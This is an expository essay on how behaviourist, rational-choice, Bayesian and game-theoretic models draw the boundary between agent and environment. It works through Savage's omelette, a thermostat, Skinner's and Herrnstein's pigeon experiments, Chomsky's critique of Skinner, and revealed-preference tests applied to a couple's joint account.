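# The agent-environment boundary in behaviourist, rational-choice, Bayesian and game-theoretic models

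## What a line between agent and environment does in a model

In psychology, economics, statistics and game theory, an agent is whatever a modeller treats as the source of acts or choices. The environment is everything the modeller treats as given to the agent, and the boundary is the division between the two. An agent may be a pigeon, a household, a firm, a state, or one person at one moment of a life. Every formal account of behaviour or choice has to put the boundary somewhere. Several classic accounts put it somewhere other than the human skin, though most modellers choose the skin without comment because it looks like the natural place.

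### What goes into a model of an agent

In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) builds a complete model of a choice about making an omelette. A wife has just broken five good eggs into a bowl when her husband comes in and offers to finish the omelette. A sixth egg, which may be rotten, lies unbroken beside the bowl. The husband can break it into the bowl with the others, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away.

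Those three options are the acts, which the modeller takes to be fully under the agent's control. "Good" and "rotten" are the two states. A state describes everything relevant to the problem that the agent is uncertain about and does not control. Each act in each state produces a consequence, which is what the agent cares about. Breaking the egg into the bowl yields a six-egg omelette if the egg is good; if it is rotten, there is no omelette and five good eggs go to waste. Using the saucer protects the five eggs but leaves a saucer to wash. Savage defines an act as a function that assigns a consequence to each state, so two acts with the same consequences in every state are the same act.

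Besides that core, a modeller needs inputs, which are whatever the agent learns before it acts, and goals, which in a model of choice are a ranking of consequences. The modeller also needs constraints. For example, Savage stipulates that the sixth egg must go into the omelette or to waste, so the husband cannot put it back in the fridge.

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon pointed out in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that anyone who selects a model's constraints is already assuming which variables the agent controls and which it must take as fixed. A modeller therefore cannot list the acts before drawing the boundary, because the list already sets it. In Savage's omelette example, the boundary runs between husband and wife. The wife broke the five eggs, and Savage mentions that she will be "justifiably furious" if the omelette fails, but she has no acts in the model,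 so she belongs to the environment, along with the sixth egg. Another modeller could have treated the couple as a single agent.

### Four jobs for one line

The most obvious function of the boundary is to separate what the agent chooses from what it has to accept. This division need not follow the body. Simon warned that part of the environment may lie "within the skin of the biological organism". An animal's top speed and the limits on how much it can compute restrict what it can do as firmly as a wall does. The agent can also know about things outside the boundary. A commuter may know the timetable by heart and still has to take it as given.

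Where a model draws the line between agent and environment is therefore a separate matter from what the agent knows directly and what it has to infer. The husband sees a shell and infers the condition of the egg. Savage's rational person knows all of logic and arithmetic, and so cannot be uncertain about a distant digit of π, which anyone could in principle work out. An agent with the limited computing power that Simon describes would presumably have to treat that digit as unknown. Simon also observed that a state of information may as well be a characteristic of the decision-maker as of the environment, so calling the agent ill-informed and calling the environment uninformative can describe the same situation.

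The line also determines whose goals count. Savage lets consequences include almost anything, among them the approval of friends and the well-being of others, so the wife's anger can count in the husband's decision. But it counts only as much as he minds it, and the model leaves out her own ranking of breakfasts. To count her ranking in its own right, the modeller has to add her as a second agent or treat the couple as a single agent. Simon described a version of the second approach, in which the modeller can replace the single number that measures an outcome's value with a list of numbers, one for each member of the group. Some outcomes may then no longer be comparable, since one may be better for her and worse for him.

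Finally, the boundary separates what the modeller wants to explain from what the modeller uses to explain it. In another essay, Simon called behaviour rational, in one sense of the word, when it suits given goals under given conditions. He noted that this leaves little to the actor, because once the goals are fixed, the environment determines which behaviour is rational. The computer scientist Judea Pearl makes a related point about causes. The models Pearl uses contain "exogenous" variables, which are background conditions for which the modeller supplies no mechanism, and everything else depends on them. Pearl's lecture *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect* illustrates the choice of boundary with a drawing by Descartes of a hand, an eye and the light that travels between them. The moving hand causes the light ray to change its angle if the modeller studies the part with the object in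 it, but the light ray causes the hand to move if the modeller studies the part with the brain in it. If the modeller puts the entire universe inside the boundary, nobody remains outside to intervene, and on Pearl's account causality disappears.

Pearl's other example is taxation. While economists gather their data, governments raise and lower taxes in response to economic conditions and political pressure, so the tax rate is one of the variables to explain. When an official then compares two possible rates, the official treats the rate as a choice made outside the model.

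These four divisions need not fall in the same place. An animal cannot choose its top speed, so a model of its choices puts that speed in the environment, even though the animal itself bears the exhaustion of running that fast. Much of the disagreement about who or what counts as an agent arises because theorists use the line for different purposes and so draw it in different places.

### The thermostat

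A household thermostat is simple enough to show what happens when the line between agent and environment moves. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson describes a typical one in *Mind and Nature* (1979). A strip made of two metals bends with the temperature of the room. When the room cools below one point, the strip closes a switch and the furnace comes on. When the room warms past a higher point, the switch opens and the furnace goes off, so the temperature swings around a middle value. A householder who has felt cold lately can raise that value with a knob on the box.

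A modeller can draw the line around the dial (the setting and the switch), around the whole device, or around the device and its owner. In the table, "goal" is only the modeller's word for what the system's behaviour tends towards.

| Line around | Acts | Inputs | Goal | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dial | Switch on, switch off | The thermometer's signal | A reading near the setting | Thermometer, furnace, house, weather, owner |
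| The whole device | Heat the house or leave it | The temperature of the air | Air near the setting | House, weather, owner |
| The device and its owner | Heat the house or leave it, change the setting | The temperature of the air and how it feels on the skin | The owner's comfort | House, weather, the owner's past |

The smallest of these agents, the dial alone, is workable. In the thermostat model that comes with NetLogo, a program for building simulations, the control rule takes two inputs, the goal temperature and the actual temperature, and controls only the heater. Heat takes time to travel from the heater to the thermometer. If the agent is the dial, that delay is part of the environment, and a better rule would anticipate it by switching the heater off early. If the agent is the whole device, part of the delay is the agent's own slowness. Similarly, a faulty thermometer is a defect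 in the agent if the agent is the whole device, but if the agent is only the dial, the fault lies in the environment and the dial may be responding correctly to wrong readings.

Moving the line outward also changes explanations, because a setting that was treated as fixed becomes the result of a wider process. If a furnace starts at six in the evening and the line encloses the dial but not the owner, the furnace started because the signal fell below a threshold, and the setting is taken as given. If the line also encloses the owner, the setting needs explaining too, and perhaps the owner turned the knob after a chilly week. Bateson widens the system further to include what changes a person's tolerance of cold. It drops after long residence in the tropics and rises with hardship, and someone who becomes a monk or a soldier may acquire a new threshold along with the new status.

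Bateson wondered whether the alternation between correcting towards a setting and changing the setting belongs to the phenomena or is an artefact of the description. Some writers hold that agency itself depends on a frame of reference in this way. Where the line between agent and environment is drawn can change a model's calculations. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, programmers may formulate the same problem in different ways. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that the value functions, which give the reward to expect from each situation, differ with the boundary.

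### Ann and Bob

Ann and Bob are a couple who take turns shopping from a joint account. Ann's credence that it will rain is 0.6, and Bob's is 0.4. They are also bridge partners. Each of these facts introduces one of the basic terms.

Ann prefers apples to pears if she would take the apples when offered only those two. This is Savage's loose definition of preference. He thought it important that a person's decisions should settle what they prefer, rather than their answers to questions about inner feelings. Utility represents preferences as numbers, with a higher number for whatever the agent prefers. If the numbers only have to keep the order, 2 for apples and 1 for pears works as well as 200 and 3. Under uncertainty, the gaps between the numbers matter too. Savage proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, the average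 of the utilities of an act's consequences, weighted by their probabilities. Sugden (1991) explains in *Rational Choice* that the numbers are then fixed except for the choice of a zero and a unit, much as with Celsius and Fahrenheit.

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Frank Ramsey in Cambridge and Bruno de Finetti in Italy developed the idea independently in the 1920s, as *On rereading Savage* (2021) recounts. Savage tied credence to choice. Suppose Ann can choose between £100 if it rains and £100 if it stays dry. If she likes money and chooses the first, by Savage's definition she believes rain is more probable than dry weather.

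Ann and Bob may act differently if they disagree about the chance of rain, even when they want the same things. Suppose Ann's credence in rain is 0.6 and Bob's is 0.4. Both assign a utility of 5 to carrying an umbrella, whatever the weather, 10 to walking without one in the dry, and 0 to getting soaked. For Ann, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4, so she carries it. For Bob, it has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so he leaves it behind. On the view of probability that Savage defended, neither need be making a mistake, because two reasonable people may draw different degrees of confidence from the same evidence. But if Ann and Bob are one agent, that agent has two credences in rain, and it is unclear which one to use in calculating expected utility.

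Bridge is a game in the technical sense, a situation in which several players each have options and what each player gets also depends on what the others do. According to Pagat's *Contract Bridge*, a guide to the rules, bridge has "four players in two fixed partnerships". As partners, Ann and Bob win and lose together, so they have the same goal, but they have different knowledge because Ann holds her own cards and cannot look at Bob's.

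A modeller can treat two people who share a budget as one agent or two. Their bank statement shows a single stream of purchases, as one person's would. But if asked about the chance of rain, they may give two different probabilities, where one person would ordinarily give one. As bridge partners, they would be two players on one side. Savage called the chooser a "person", but added that his theory might apply to "families, corporations, or nations", perhaps even better than to individuals.

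### Four accounts of the agent

Behaviourism is the school of psychology that explains an organism's behaviour by its surroundings and the consequences of its past behaviour. A strict behaviourist treats an inner wish or intention as one more thing to explain. To explain Ann's shopping, they would ask what happened after her earlier trips.

Rational-choice theory, the standard theory in economics, explains an agent's behaviour as choosing the option it most prefers among those available. Sugden notes that some economists treat the theory only as a way to predict behaviour, whereas Sugden is concerned with how a rational agent ought to choose. Both readings depend heavily on the division between options and constraints.

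In Bayesian theory, an agent's credences should obey the rules of probability, and the agent should revise them by Bayes's rule. This means that the new credence in a hypothesis should equal the old credence in it on the supposition that the evidence is true. Economists have merged this with rational choice. Giocoli's *From Wald to Savage* says that a rational agent in their models maximises expected utility and also revises beliefs by Bayes's rule.

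Game theory, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out in a 1944 book, deals with agents whose environment contains other agents. According to Sugden, a rational player should treat an opponent's acts as if they were states of nature, like the weather, yet also recognise that the opponent is rational in the same sense. For Ann, the woman on her left at the bridge table is both part of the environment and a fellow agent.

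## Behaviourism: behaviour explained from outside the organism

Behaviourism gives the agent a smaller role in explaining behaviour than the other three accounts do. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner, its best-known advocate, wanted to predict and control what an individual organism does by studying what has happened to it.

### A pigeon raises its head

One of Skinner's demonstrations uses a hungry pigeon in a quiet box, with a food tray that the experimenter can open electrically. The experimenter looks across the bird's head at a scale on the far wall, notes the head's usual height, and picks a line that it seldom reaches. From then on, the experimenter opens the tray briefly whenever the head rises above that line. Almost at once the bird raises its head above the line more often. It also starts to reach higher lines, so the experimenter can raise the requirement. Within a minute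 or two the bird is holding itself differently, and its head rarely drops below the first line.

Skinner called this process operant conditioning. The food is a reinforcer, a consequence that makes the behaviour it follows more frequent. Each raising of the head is a response. The experimenter cannot predict or control a response that has already happened, but can predict that similar ones will follow. Skinner's unit is therefore the whole class of movements that bring the head above the line, and he called this class an operant. Savage also sorted acts by their consequences, but he counted anything the agent cares about as a consequence, whereas Skinner used physical effects that an observer can measure.

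The response also depends on the setting. If the tray works only while a signal light is on, the pigeon eventually stretches its neck only when the light is on. The full unit therefore has three terms (the light, the stretch and the food), and the experimenter measures the change in how often the stretch recurs in that setting. The light makes the movement more probable but does not force it, as a puff of air forces a blink. Other conditions also affect the probability. A pigeon that has just eaten does not stretch its neck, even when the light is on. If the food stops permanently, the response dies away, though this can take a long time if the food came only occasionally. After some schedules of this kind, a pigeon may respond as many as 10,000 times before it more or less stops.

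The same analysis fits Ann in an orchard where the red apples are sweet and all the others are sour. Redness is the setting, picking and eating is the response, and sweetness is the consequence. After a few visits she picks mostly red apples. Skinner would not add, as most people would, that Ann has learned that red apples are sweet. He thought it inaccurate even to report that the pigeon learns it will get food by stretching its neck, since people observed only a consequence and a change in how often the pigeon stretched its neck.

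### Where the causes are

In Skinner's analysis, the organism is where behaviour occurs, and the causes lie in its history. In *About Behaviorism*, he wrote that a science of behaviour must assume that genetic and environmental histories, rather than "the person himself as an initiating, creative agent", control what a person does. He added that no other part of the behaviourist position had raised more violent objections.

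Skinner accepted that some behaviour is innate and rejected only explanations that rely on a hypothetical "inner causal agent" (Midgley, 1997), although critics often accused him of believing that a newborn is a blank slate. He compared conditioning to natural selection, because new forms of behaviour persist if something reinforces them, much as mutations persist or vanish according to their consequences for survival. So an organism's genes are also the product of a history with an environment, in this case the history of its species.

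Skinner's argument against inner causes starts from a chain with three links: a man goes without water, becomes thirsty, and drinks. If the only evidence of thirst is that he drinks, then "he drinks because he is thirsty" only restates that he drinks. If the evidence is that he has had no water since yesterday, we could have predicted the drinking directly from the hours without water. Anyone who wants to make him drink also has to change the first link, for example by withholding water or salting his food. Skinner did not deny that inner states exist, but he thought an analysis of causes could skip them.

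This argument from convenience is weaker than it first looks. Skinner granted that an independent measurement of the middle link would allow a prediction without any knowledge of the past. He also listed heat, exercise, salt and loss of blood among the things that make drinking more likely, and the longer the list, the more useful it would be to measure the one condition they all produce. In *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society*, he acknowledged gaps in time and space between behaviour and the events that explain it, and found it natural to fill them with an account of the organism's state. A pigeon that stretches its neck today because of yesterday's food must have carried some change overnight. Skinner held that this change was an effect of the pigeon's history and could not be the starting point of an explanation.

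Skinner applied this to achievements as well as to pecking. He wrote in an essay in *Cumulative Record* that if the environment sets a poet's behaviour going, it must get the credit for the poem.

### What the skin marks

Skinner took "environment" to mean any event capable of affecting the organism, including some events inside it, so he did not quite draw the line between organism and environment at the skin. An inflamed tooth acts on its owner much as a hot stove does, except that nobody else can feel the tooth. Skinner wrote in *Contingencies of Reinforcement*, Chapter 8, that the "skin is not that important as a boundary", because private and public events have the same kinds of physical dimensions. Simon also put part of the environment inside the skin, but he was thinking of limits that the organism cannot choose, whereas Skinner was thinking of events that stimulate it.

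Other behaviourists left private events out of science because two observers cannot both check them. Skinner objected that this still allowed for a separate mental world that science could not study. In *Contingencies of Reinforcement*, Skinner (1969) compared private events to the movement of the earth when someone tosses a penny. Nobody can measure the slight downward push that the toss gives the earth, but physicists assume it because their account would otherwise be inconsistent.

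Privacy does make it harder to teach words for inner states. Parents can teach a child to say "red" because they and the child can both see red things. They cannot feel the child's toothache, so they rely on visible signs, such as a hand held to the jaw, which do not always accompany the ache. Skinner concluded that people's vocabulary for their inner lives is unreliable, and that they acquire it because others keep asking them what they are doing and why. He wrote that, strangely, the community teaches the individual to "know himself". He also expected the line between public and private to shift as instruments improve, for instance by amplifying the tiny movements of the mouth and throat in silent speech. The skin therefore marks only the limit of what other people can observe at present.

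The risk of this approach is that a theorist can infer a private event whenever public events fail to explain something. Skinner saw this risk and asked how anyone could go home covertly, because a behaviourist might be tempted to say that people who say they were "on the point of going home" had already begun to go home on a scale too small to see.

Skinner likewise explained the self as a set of responses with its own history of reinforcement, not as an agent inside the organism. On this view, one organism can have several selves. A pious churchgoer on Sunday can be an unscrupulous businessman on Monday because church and work have reinforced different behaviour. Skinner explained self-control in the same way. When a man puts his hands in his pockets to stop himself biting his nails, one set of responses changes the conditions for another set with a different history.

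### Forty rewards on one key, twenty on the other

So far there has been one response at a time, but an organism usually has several open to it. Richard Herrnstein, a psychologist at Harvard, studied how pigeons divide their pecks between two keys. Like the economist Paul Samuelson, who owed something to behaviourism, Herrnstein could study choice without relying on what the chooser says about it. The result, which psychologists call the matching law, is that the share of responses equals the share of rewards:

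pecks on key 1 ÷ all pecks = rewards on key 1 ÷ all rewards

Suppose a pigeon gets 40 rewards an hour from the left key and 20 from the right. The left key supplies 40 ÷ 60, or two thirds, of the rewards, so the law predicts that it will receive two thirds of the pecks. If the bird pecks 3,000 times in the hour, it should peck the left key about 2,000 times and the right key about 1,000 times, rather than settle on the better key.

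*Relative and Absolute Strength of Response* (Herrnstein, 1961) reports an experiment on three pigeons kept at 80% of their normal weight. The birds could peck two keys for food. Each key had its own timer, which made a reward available after an unpredictable interval, and the next peck on that key then gave the bird four seconds at the grain. Pecking faster therefore brought in little extra food. Herrnstein varied the average interval on each key but kept the total at 40 rewards an hour. In the two-to-one condition, the intervals averaged 2.25 and 4.5 minutes, or about 27 rewards an hour on one key and 13 on the other. In other conditions, the two keys rewarded pecks equally often, one did so five times as often as the other, or one gave no rewards. The birds had between 17 and 45 sessions in each condition. Over the last five, each key's share of pecks differed from its share of rewards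 by about 8% at most.

They matched only because no peck could earn food for 1.5 seconds after a bird switched keys. Without this delay, two of the birds got about 66% of their rewards from one key but gave it only 50% and 56% of their pecks. Herrnstein thought that food sometimes followed the first peck after a switch, and so reinforced switching as well as pecking. He suspected that a longer delay might make the birds give the better key a larger share of their pecks than its share of the rewards. The law therefore depends partly on how the experimenter arranged the box.

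Herrnstein showed that a pigeon could match perfectly without comparing the two keys, by responding to each as if the other did not exist. Suppose the rate of pecking on each key is a constant *k* times the rate of reward on that key. Then 40 rewards an hour on one key produce 40*k* pecks, and 20 on the other produce 20*k*. The constant cancels, so the first key gets 40*k* ÷ 60*k*, or two thirds, of the pecks, which is also its share of the rewards.

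Animals with only one key do not behave as this explanation predicts. Herrnstein noted that their rate of responding rises with the rate of reward but tends to level off. He later proposed an equation in which the rate also depends on rewards from other sources: responses = *k* × *r* ÷ (*r* + *r*ₑ), where *r* is the reward for the response in question and *r*ₑ is all other reward. With *k* at 100 pecks a minute and 40 rewards an hour for pecking, a pigeon with 10 other rewards an hour would peck 80 times a minute, and one with 40 others would peck 50 times. McDowell (1982) describes this as the difference between a "barren" environment and a "rich" one. With two keys the equation still yields matching, because both denominators include all the rewards and therefore cancel. But the pecking on each key now depends on the reward from the other, so Herrnstein's earlier account, in which the pigeon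 treated the keys separately, no longer holds.

Both versions explain behaviour by rewards, without reference to preferences or beliefs. Yet the pigeon partly controls these rewards. A timer can make food available, but the bird has to peck to get it, and Herrnstein noted that a slow responder would earn rewards less often than the schedule allows. A bird that pecked only the left key would get all its food there and so satisfy the matching law exactly, whatever the timer on the right was doing. Herrnstein's schedules keep the effect of the bird's behaviour on its rewards weak, which is why the rewards can look like an independent cause.

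### Dewey's circuit

In 1896, before Skinner was born, the American philosopher John Dewey objected to a clean division between stimulus and response. He was criticising the "reflex arc", the idea that a sensation comes in, something happens in the middle, and a movement goes out. In the standard example, the light of a candle makes a child reach for it, and the burn makes the child pull back.

Dewey replied in *The Reflex Arc Concept in Psychology* that the sequence begins with looking, which already involves moving the eyes and head, rather than with a sensation of light. While the child reaches, the eyes guide the hand, and the reaching keeps the eyes on the candle. After the burn, the child next sees the candle as a light that means pain on contact. A child who has sometimes found food and sometimes a flame when reaching does not yet know which kind of light this is, so the stimulus is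 as unsettled as the response. Dewey concluded that stimulus and response are phases of "a circuit, not an arc". The terms name the parts that events play in an activity, and the same event can play either.

Dewey's criticism applies only partly to Skinner. An operant needs no sensation to set it off, and its consequences affect later behaviour, so Skinner's analysis includes a circuit from the start. He also allowed that a person throwing a ball times each movement by the feel of the one before, which makes the same movement a response and then a stimulus. Dewey's argument does undermine any suggestion that events are naturally either stimuli or responses. In the pigeon's box, the light is the stimulus because the experimenter controls it and wants to know what the bird will do. When there is no experimenter, an observer has to decide where in the circuit to start.

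### The remark about the painting

That decision was the weak point that the linguist Noam Chomsky attacked after Skinner extended his analysis to speech in *Verbal Behavior* (1957). One of Skinner's examples was a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch", a remark he attributed to subtle properties of the picture. But the person could equally have said that the painting was hanging too low or clashed with the wallpaper, or asked whether anyone remembered last summer's camping trip. In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, Chomsky (1959) observed that Skinner could always attribute each of these remarks to another property of the painting, but only after hearing it. Chomsky argued that stimuli identified only from the response are no longer part of the outside world and are "driven back into the organism".

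If this is right, Skinner's boundary fails. He placed the causes of behaviour outside the organism, where anyone could measure them beforehand, but here what counts as the cause depends on how the speaker happened to interpret the painting, which is the kind of mental fact he wanted to do without.

Chomsky also objected to how Skinner used the terms "stimulus" and "response". If "stimulus" covers every physical event that an organism can react to, and "response" covers everything it does, then nobody has shown that responses follow lawfully from stimuli. If the terms cover only pairs that experimenters have found to be lawfully connected, then behaviour is lawful by definition, but most of what people do no longer counts as behaviour. Chomsky accused Skinner of relying on the narrow definitions to claim scientific rigour while using the broad ones to claim wide scope.

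Chomsky accepted working from observable inputs and outputs, which he thought were the only data available without evidence from neurophysiology. He disagreed with Skinner about how much the organism contributes between the two. Skinner thought the speaker's contribution was small, while Chomsky expected it to be complex, a product of inborn structure and maturation as well as experience. If Chomsky was right, a record of past rewards would be of little help in predicting a sentence.

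Skinner did not reply to Chomsky, and later admitted in *Cumulative Record* that he had no doubt been "shirking a responsibility". The psychologist Kenneth MacCorquodale replied for him in *On Chomsky's review of Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1970). He argued that Skinner's book offered the hypothesis that the laws found in the laboratory also cover speech, and that Chomsky had faulted it for not being a proven theory. He also pointed out that in Skinner's system a remark has several causes at once: the painting, the listener, the conversation up to that point and the speaker's past. Someone looking at the painting is likely to say "Dutch" if asked about schools of art, and to mention the wallpaper if the host has just redecorated.

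This answers the charge that the stimulus must move inside the organism, because an observer could in principle record the question and the redecoration before the visitor speaks. It does not produce a prediction, however, since nobody has a full record of a visitor's past conversations. Skinner compared his method to geophysics, which uses laws from the laboratory to interpret the earth's core, where nobody can experiment. But geophysicists can test their ideas about the core against the paths of earthquake waves, and it is hard to see what comparable evidence could test an explanation of a remark about wallpaper. Palmer (2006), in *On Chomsky's Appraisal of Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, holds that Chomsky misunderstood the place of Skinner's work in science, but Chomsky's point about prediction still seems to stand.

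The psychologist Howard Rachlin instead placed the mind outside the organism. In his view, mental terms name patterns of observable behaviour that stretch over long periods. An older, related idea in philosophy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls analytical behaviourism, is that to say someone has a belief is to say what they might do in various situations. For Rachlin, Bob's love of Dutch painting consists of years of museum visits, borrowed books and detours to Delft, rather than a state that switches on in front of a picture. One complaint about the wallpaper is a tiny part of that pattern, and explaining it doesn't require finding a special property of the canvas.

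A drawback of Rachlin's view is that a mental term no longer refers to anything that happens at a single moment. If Bob has a toothache for a minute and hides it completely, Skinner can say that a private stimulus occurred, but Rachlin has very little behaviour to point to. We also can't tell from the pattern of Bob's behaviour what he will say next.

### Two organisms on one bank statement

Behaviourism recognises no agents if an agent has to be where a chain of causes begins. Even the experimenter who opens the food tray has a history of reinforcement, and a pigeon that performs well reinforces the experimenter's habit of opening it. If an agent is only something that behaviourists attribute behaviour to, then any organism that can be conditioned qualifies, such as a rat, a pigeon or a baby, and it doesn't need to have reasons.

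A couple is harder to treat as a single organism. Skinner once extended the phrase "thinking organism" to organised groups and even complex machines, but his usual unit of analysis was the individual. He insisted that anyone who appeals to a "social force" must identify the physical events through which it reaches an organism. The skin therefore still determines how many organisms there are, even though it does not separate two kinds of cause. A meal that Bob eats does not affect Ann's behaviour unless some event also reaches Ann.

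Ann and Bob are organisms, and each is part of the other's environment. Bob smiles when Ann comes home with apples, and she then buys apples more often. After he smiles, apples tend to turn up again the following week, and he smiles more often. Each one's behaviour reinforces the other's. A behaviourist can use these two histories to explain why apples keep appearing on their bank statement, without supposing that the couple wants apples.

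## Revealed preference: consistent choice as the test of an agent

An economist reading Ann and Bob's bank statement would ask what else they could have bought with the same money. In 1938 the American economist Paul Samuelson proposed inferring what consumers prefer from what they buy at different prices and incomes, a method economists call revealed preference. It also works as a test of agency, because some sets of purchases could not have come from a single agent with stable preferences.

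### The budget and the preference

Samuelson's method divides every purchase into a budget and a preference. The budget is the prices in the shop and the money available, which together determine which combinations of goods the shopper could buy. The preference is whatever led the shopper to pick one of those combinations over the rest. Suppose Ann has £5, apples cost £1 and pears cost £2. She can afford two apples and a pear, or one apple and two pears, but not two of each. If she takes one apple and two pears, she reveals that she likes that bundle at least as much as anything else she could have bought for £5.

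Ann's environment therefore consists of whatever determines what she can afford. This includes her income, even if she determined it herself by choosing how many hours to work. Everything else that affects the purchase counts as preference, including some things that Skinner would have placed in the environment. If an advertisement leads Ann to buy pears, a behaviourist records the advertisement as an event in her environment, while the economist records only that she prefers pears.

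Chomsky objected that Skinner could identify a stimulus only after the response. This objection doesn't apply to budgets, because anyone can read the price of pears before Ann reaches the till. But the economist still infers her preference after she buys, and some preference would explain any single purchase. The method therefore can't rule anything out until there is a second purchase to compare with the first.

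### When purchases contradict each other

Economists make the comparison with a few axioms, which *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) sets out for a finite list of purchases. On occasion *t*, the shopper faces prices *p*ₜ and buys bundle *x*ₜ, which costs *p*ₜ · *x*ₜ. Bundle *x*ₜ is directly revealed preferred to bundle *x*ₛ if the shopper bought *x*ₜ when *x*ₛ would have cost no more, that is, if *p*ₜ · *x*ₛ ≤ *p*ₜ · *x*ₜ.

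Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference covers pairs of purchases. If *x*ₜ is directly revealed preferred to a different bundle *x*ₛ, then *x*ₛ must not also be directly revealed preferred to *x*ₜ. The generalised axiom, which the economist Hal Varian formulated in 1982, covers chains of purchases. If a chain of directly revealed preferences leads from *x*ₜ to *x*ₛ, then *x*ₜ must not have been cheaper than *x*ₛ when the shopper bought *x*ₛ (*p*ₛ · *x*ₜ ≥ *p*ₛ · *x*ₛ).

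*The quasi-convex Rockafellar theorem* (2026) notes that neither the weak axiom nor the generalised axiom implies the other. Suppose apples and pears both cost £1 all week, and Ann buys two apples and a pear one day and one apple and two pears the next. She violates the weak axiom but not the generalised one, which allows her to like the two bundles equally. With three or more goods, a shopper can also prefer bundle A to B, B to C and C to A without any two purchases directly contradicting each other. This cycle violates the generalised axiom but not the weak one.

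In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved the theorem that makes the generalised axiom a test of agency. A finite list of purchases satisfies the axiom if and only if every purchase maximises, within its budget, the same utility function, one that gives higher values to larger bundles. This function can always be chosen to be continuous and concave. If the data pass, an economist can therefore describe an agent who would have made exactly those purchases, though usually many different utility functions fit them.

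Ann and Bob's joint account fails the test of consistent choice after two shopping trips. On Monday apples cost £1 and pears £2, and Ann buys one apple and two pears, the bundle (1,2). By Thursday the prices have swapped, and Bob buys two apples and one pear, the bundle (2,1).

| Day and shopper | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Cost of (1,2) | Cost of (2,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, Ann | £1 | £2 | £5, bought | £4 |
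| Thursday, Bob | £2 | £1 | £4 | £5, bought |

Each of them could have bought the other's bundle and had £1 left. So the account's purchases reveal a preference for (1,2) over (2,1) on Monday and the opposite preference on Thursday, which violates both axioms.

Afriat's proof also shows directly that no utility function fits these purchases. A fit requires a utility *u* for each bundle and a positive weight *λ* for each purchase, such that *u*ₛ − *u*ₜ ≤ *λ*ₜ × (*p*ₜ · *x*ₛ − *p*ₜ · *x*ₜ) for every pair. If the shopper passed up a cheaper bundle, its utility must therefore be lower than that of the bundle they bought by at least *λ* times the price difference. On Monday (2,1) was £1 cheaper than the bundle bought, (1,2), so its utility must be lower by at least Monday's *λ*. Thursday's purchase requires the utility of (1,2) to be lower than that of (2,1) by at least Thursday's *λ*. Since both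 weights are positive, these requirements cannot both hold.

Afriat also proposed a measure of how badly a list of purchases fails the test. The economist ignores any alternative that would have cost more than a fraction *e* of what the shopper spent, and finds the largest *e* at which the contradictions disappear. For the joint account this is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8, as if the couple were careless with up to a fifth of their money. Other measures express the inconsistency as an amount of money. If the two sets of prices kept alternating, a dealer could buy each bundle on the day it cost £4 and sell it to the couple on the day they were willing to pay £5.

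Yet Ann and Bob may each be consistent. Suppose Ann wants exactly two pears with every apple, Bob wants two apples with every pear, and neither has any use for extras. Then (1,2) is Ann's best purchase with £5 on Monday, and (2,1) is Bob's best on Thursday. If Ann had made both trips, she would have bought 1¼ apples and 2½ pears on Thursday. The account would have passed the test, because that bundle would have cost £6.25 on Monday, when she had only £5.

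The test cannot show how many people were shopping. Ann and Bob would pass as one agent if they had identical tastes, while Ann alone would fail if she had made both trips but stopped liking pears on Wednesday.

### Agents without bodies

The philosopher and economist Don Ross accepts the consequence that economic agents need not correspond to people. In *The Economic Agent* (2012), he calls the agent "a reference point for ascription of a utility function", meaning an entry in an index that a modeller constructs for a particular analysis. An organism may match the entry, but the definition does not require it.

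Ross supports this with a history of the idea. The Victorian economist William Stanley Jevons saw the agent as the part of a human being concerned with material wants, which judged its satisfactions by introspection. Later economists gradually removed the psychology. Behaviourism encouraged them, but in Ross's view they mainly wanted an economics that did not depend on theories of the individual mind. On his reading, Samuelson's mathematics contains no agent, only observable demand and the preferences it implies.

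Agents returned to economics after the war, partly through general equilibrium theory, which models all the markets in an economy together. The participants in these models rank every possible state of the world and never revise the ranking, whereas real people often do. Ross concludes that if an agent is identified by its utility function, a change of preferences is a change of agent, and that this is an excellent reason not to identify agents with people. On this view, if Ann gives up sugar in June, she is the same person in July but a new economic agent. A couple may also be a single agent if the choices they make with their joint account are consistent.

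This protects the theory from inconsistent shoppers somewhat too easily. Any list of purchases will pass the test if each purchase is assigned its own agent, so something other than the purchases has to limit the number of agents. Ross proposes a practical limit, allowing economists to treat as an agent whatever gives them "predictive leverage" and fits with other established models. Assigning an agent to each purchase rules itself out because it predicts nothing, while a model with two agents predicts a good deal if the economist knows which of them is shopping on a given day. But in Ann and Bob's case the economist learns this by seeing who is at the till, and so still relies on the difference between two organisms.

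The economist Amartya Sen objected that the economic agent leaves out too much of the person. In an example adapted from his *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Bob is at a dinner party when the fruit basket reaches him with one apple left, and he politely takes nothing. If there had been two apples, he would have taken one. The extra apple reverses his choice between having an apple and having nothing, which could not happen if he were following a fixed ranking of the options. Anyone who knows about table manners would still understand his behaviour.

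A defender of revealed preference can reply that taking the last apple is a different option from taking one of two, so Bob has not contradicted himself. That seems right, but the defender then needs to know how Bob sees the options before deciding whether his choices conflict. Chomsky's objection to Skinner applies after all, because an economist who is free to redescribe the options after each choice can make any behaviour look consistent. Sen concluded that nobody can judge whether choices are consistent without information from outside the choices, such as the chooser's aims or values.

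In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen had already argued that a single ranking is too little to describe a person. He distinguished sympathy, where somebody else's suffering makes you feel worse, from commitment, where you try to stop it even though ignoring it would not make you worse off. Suppose Ann buys apples only because she promised Bob she would. If her purchases define her preferences, she prefers apples, and the economist cannot record that she kept a promise to her own disadvantage.

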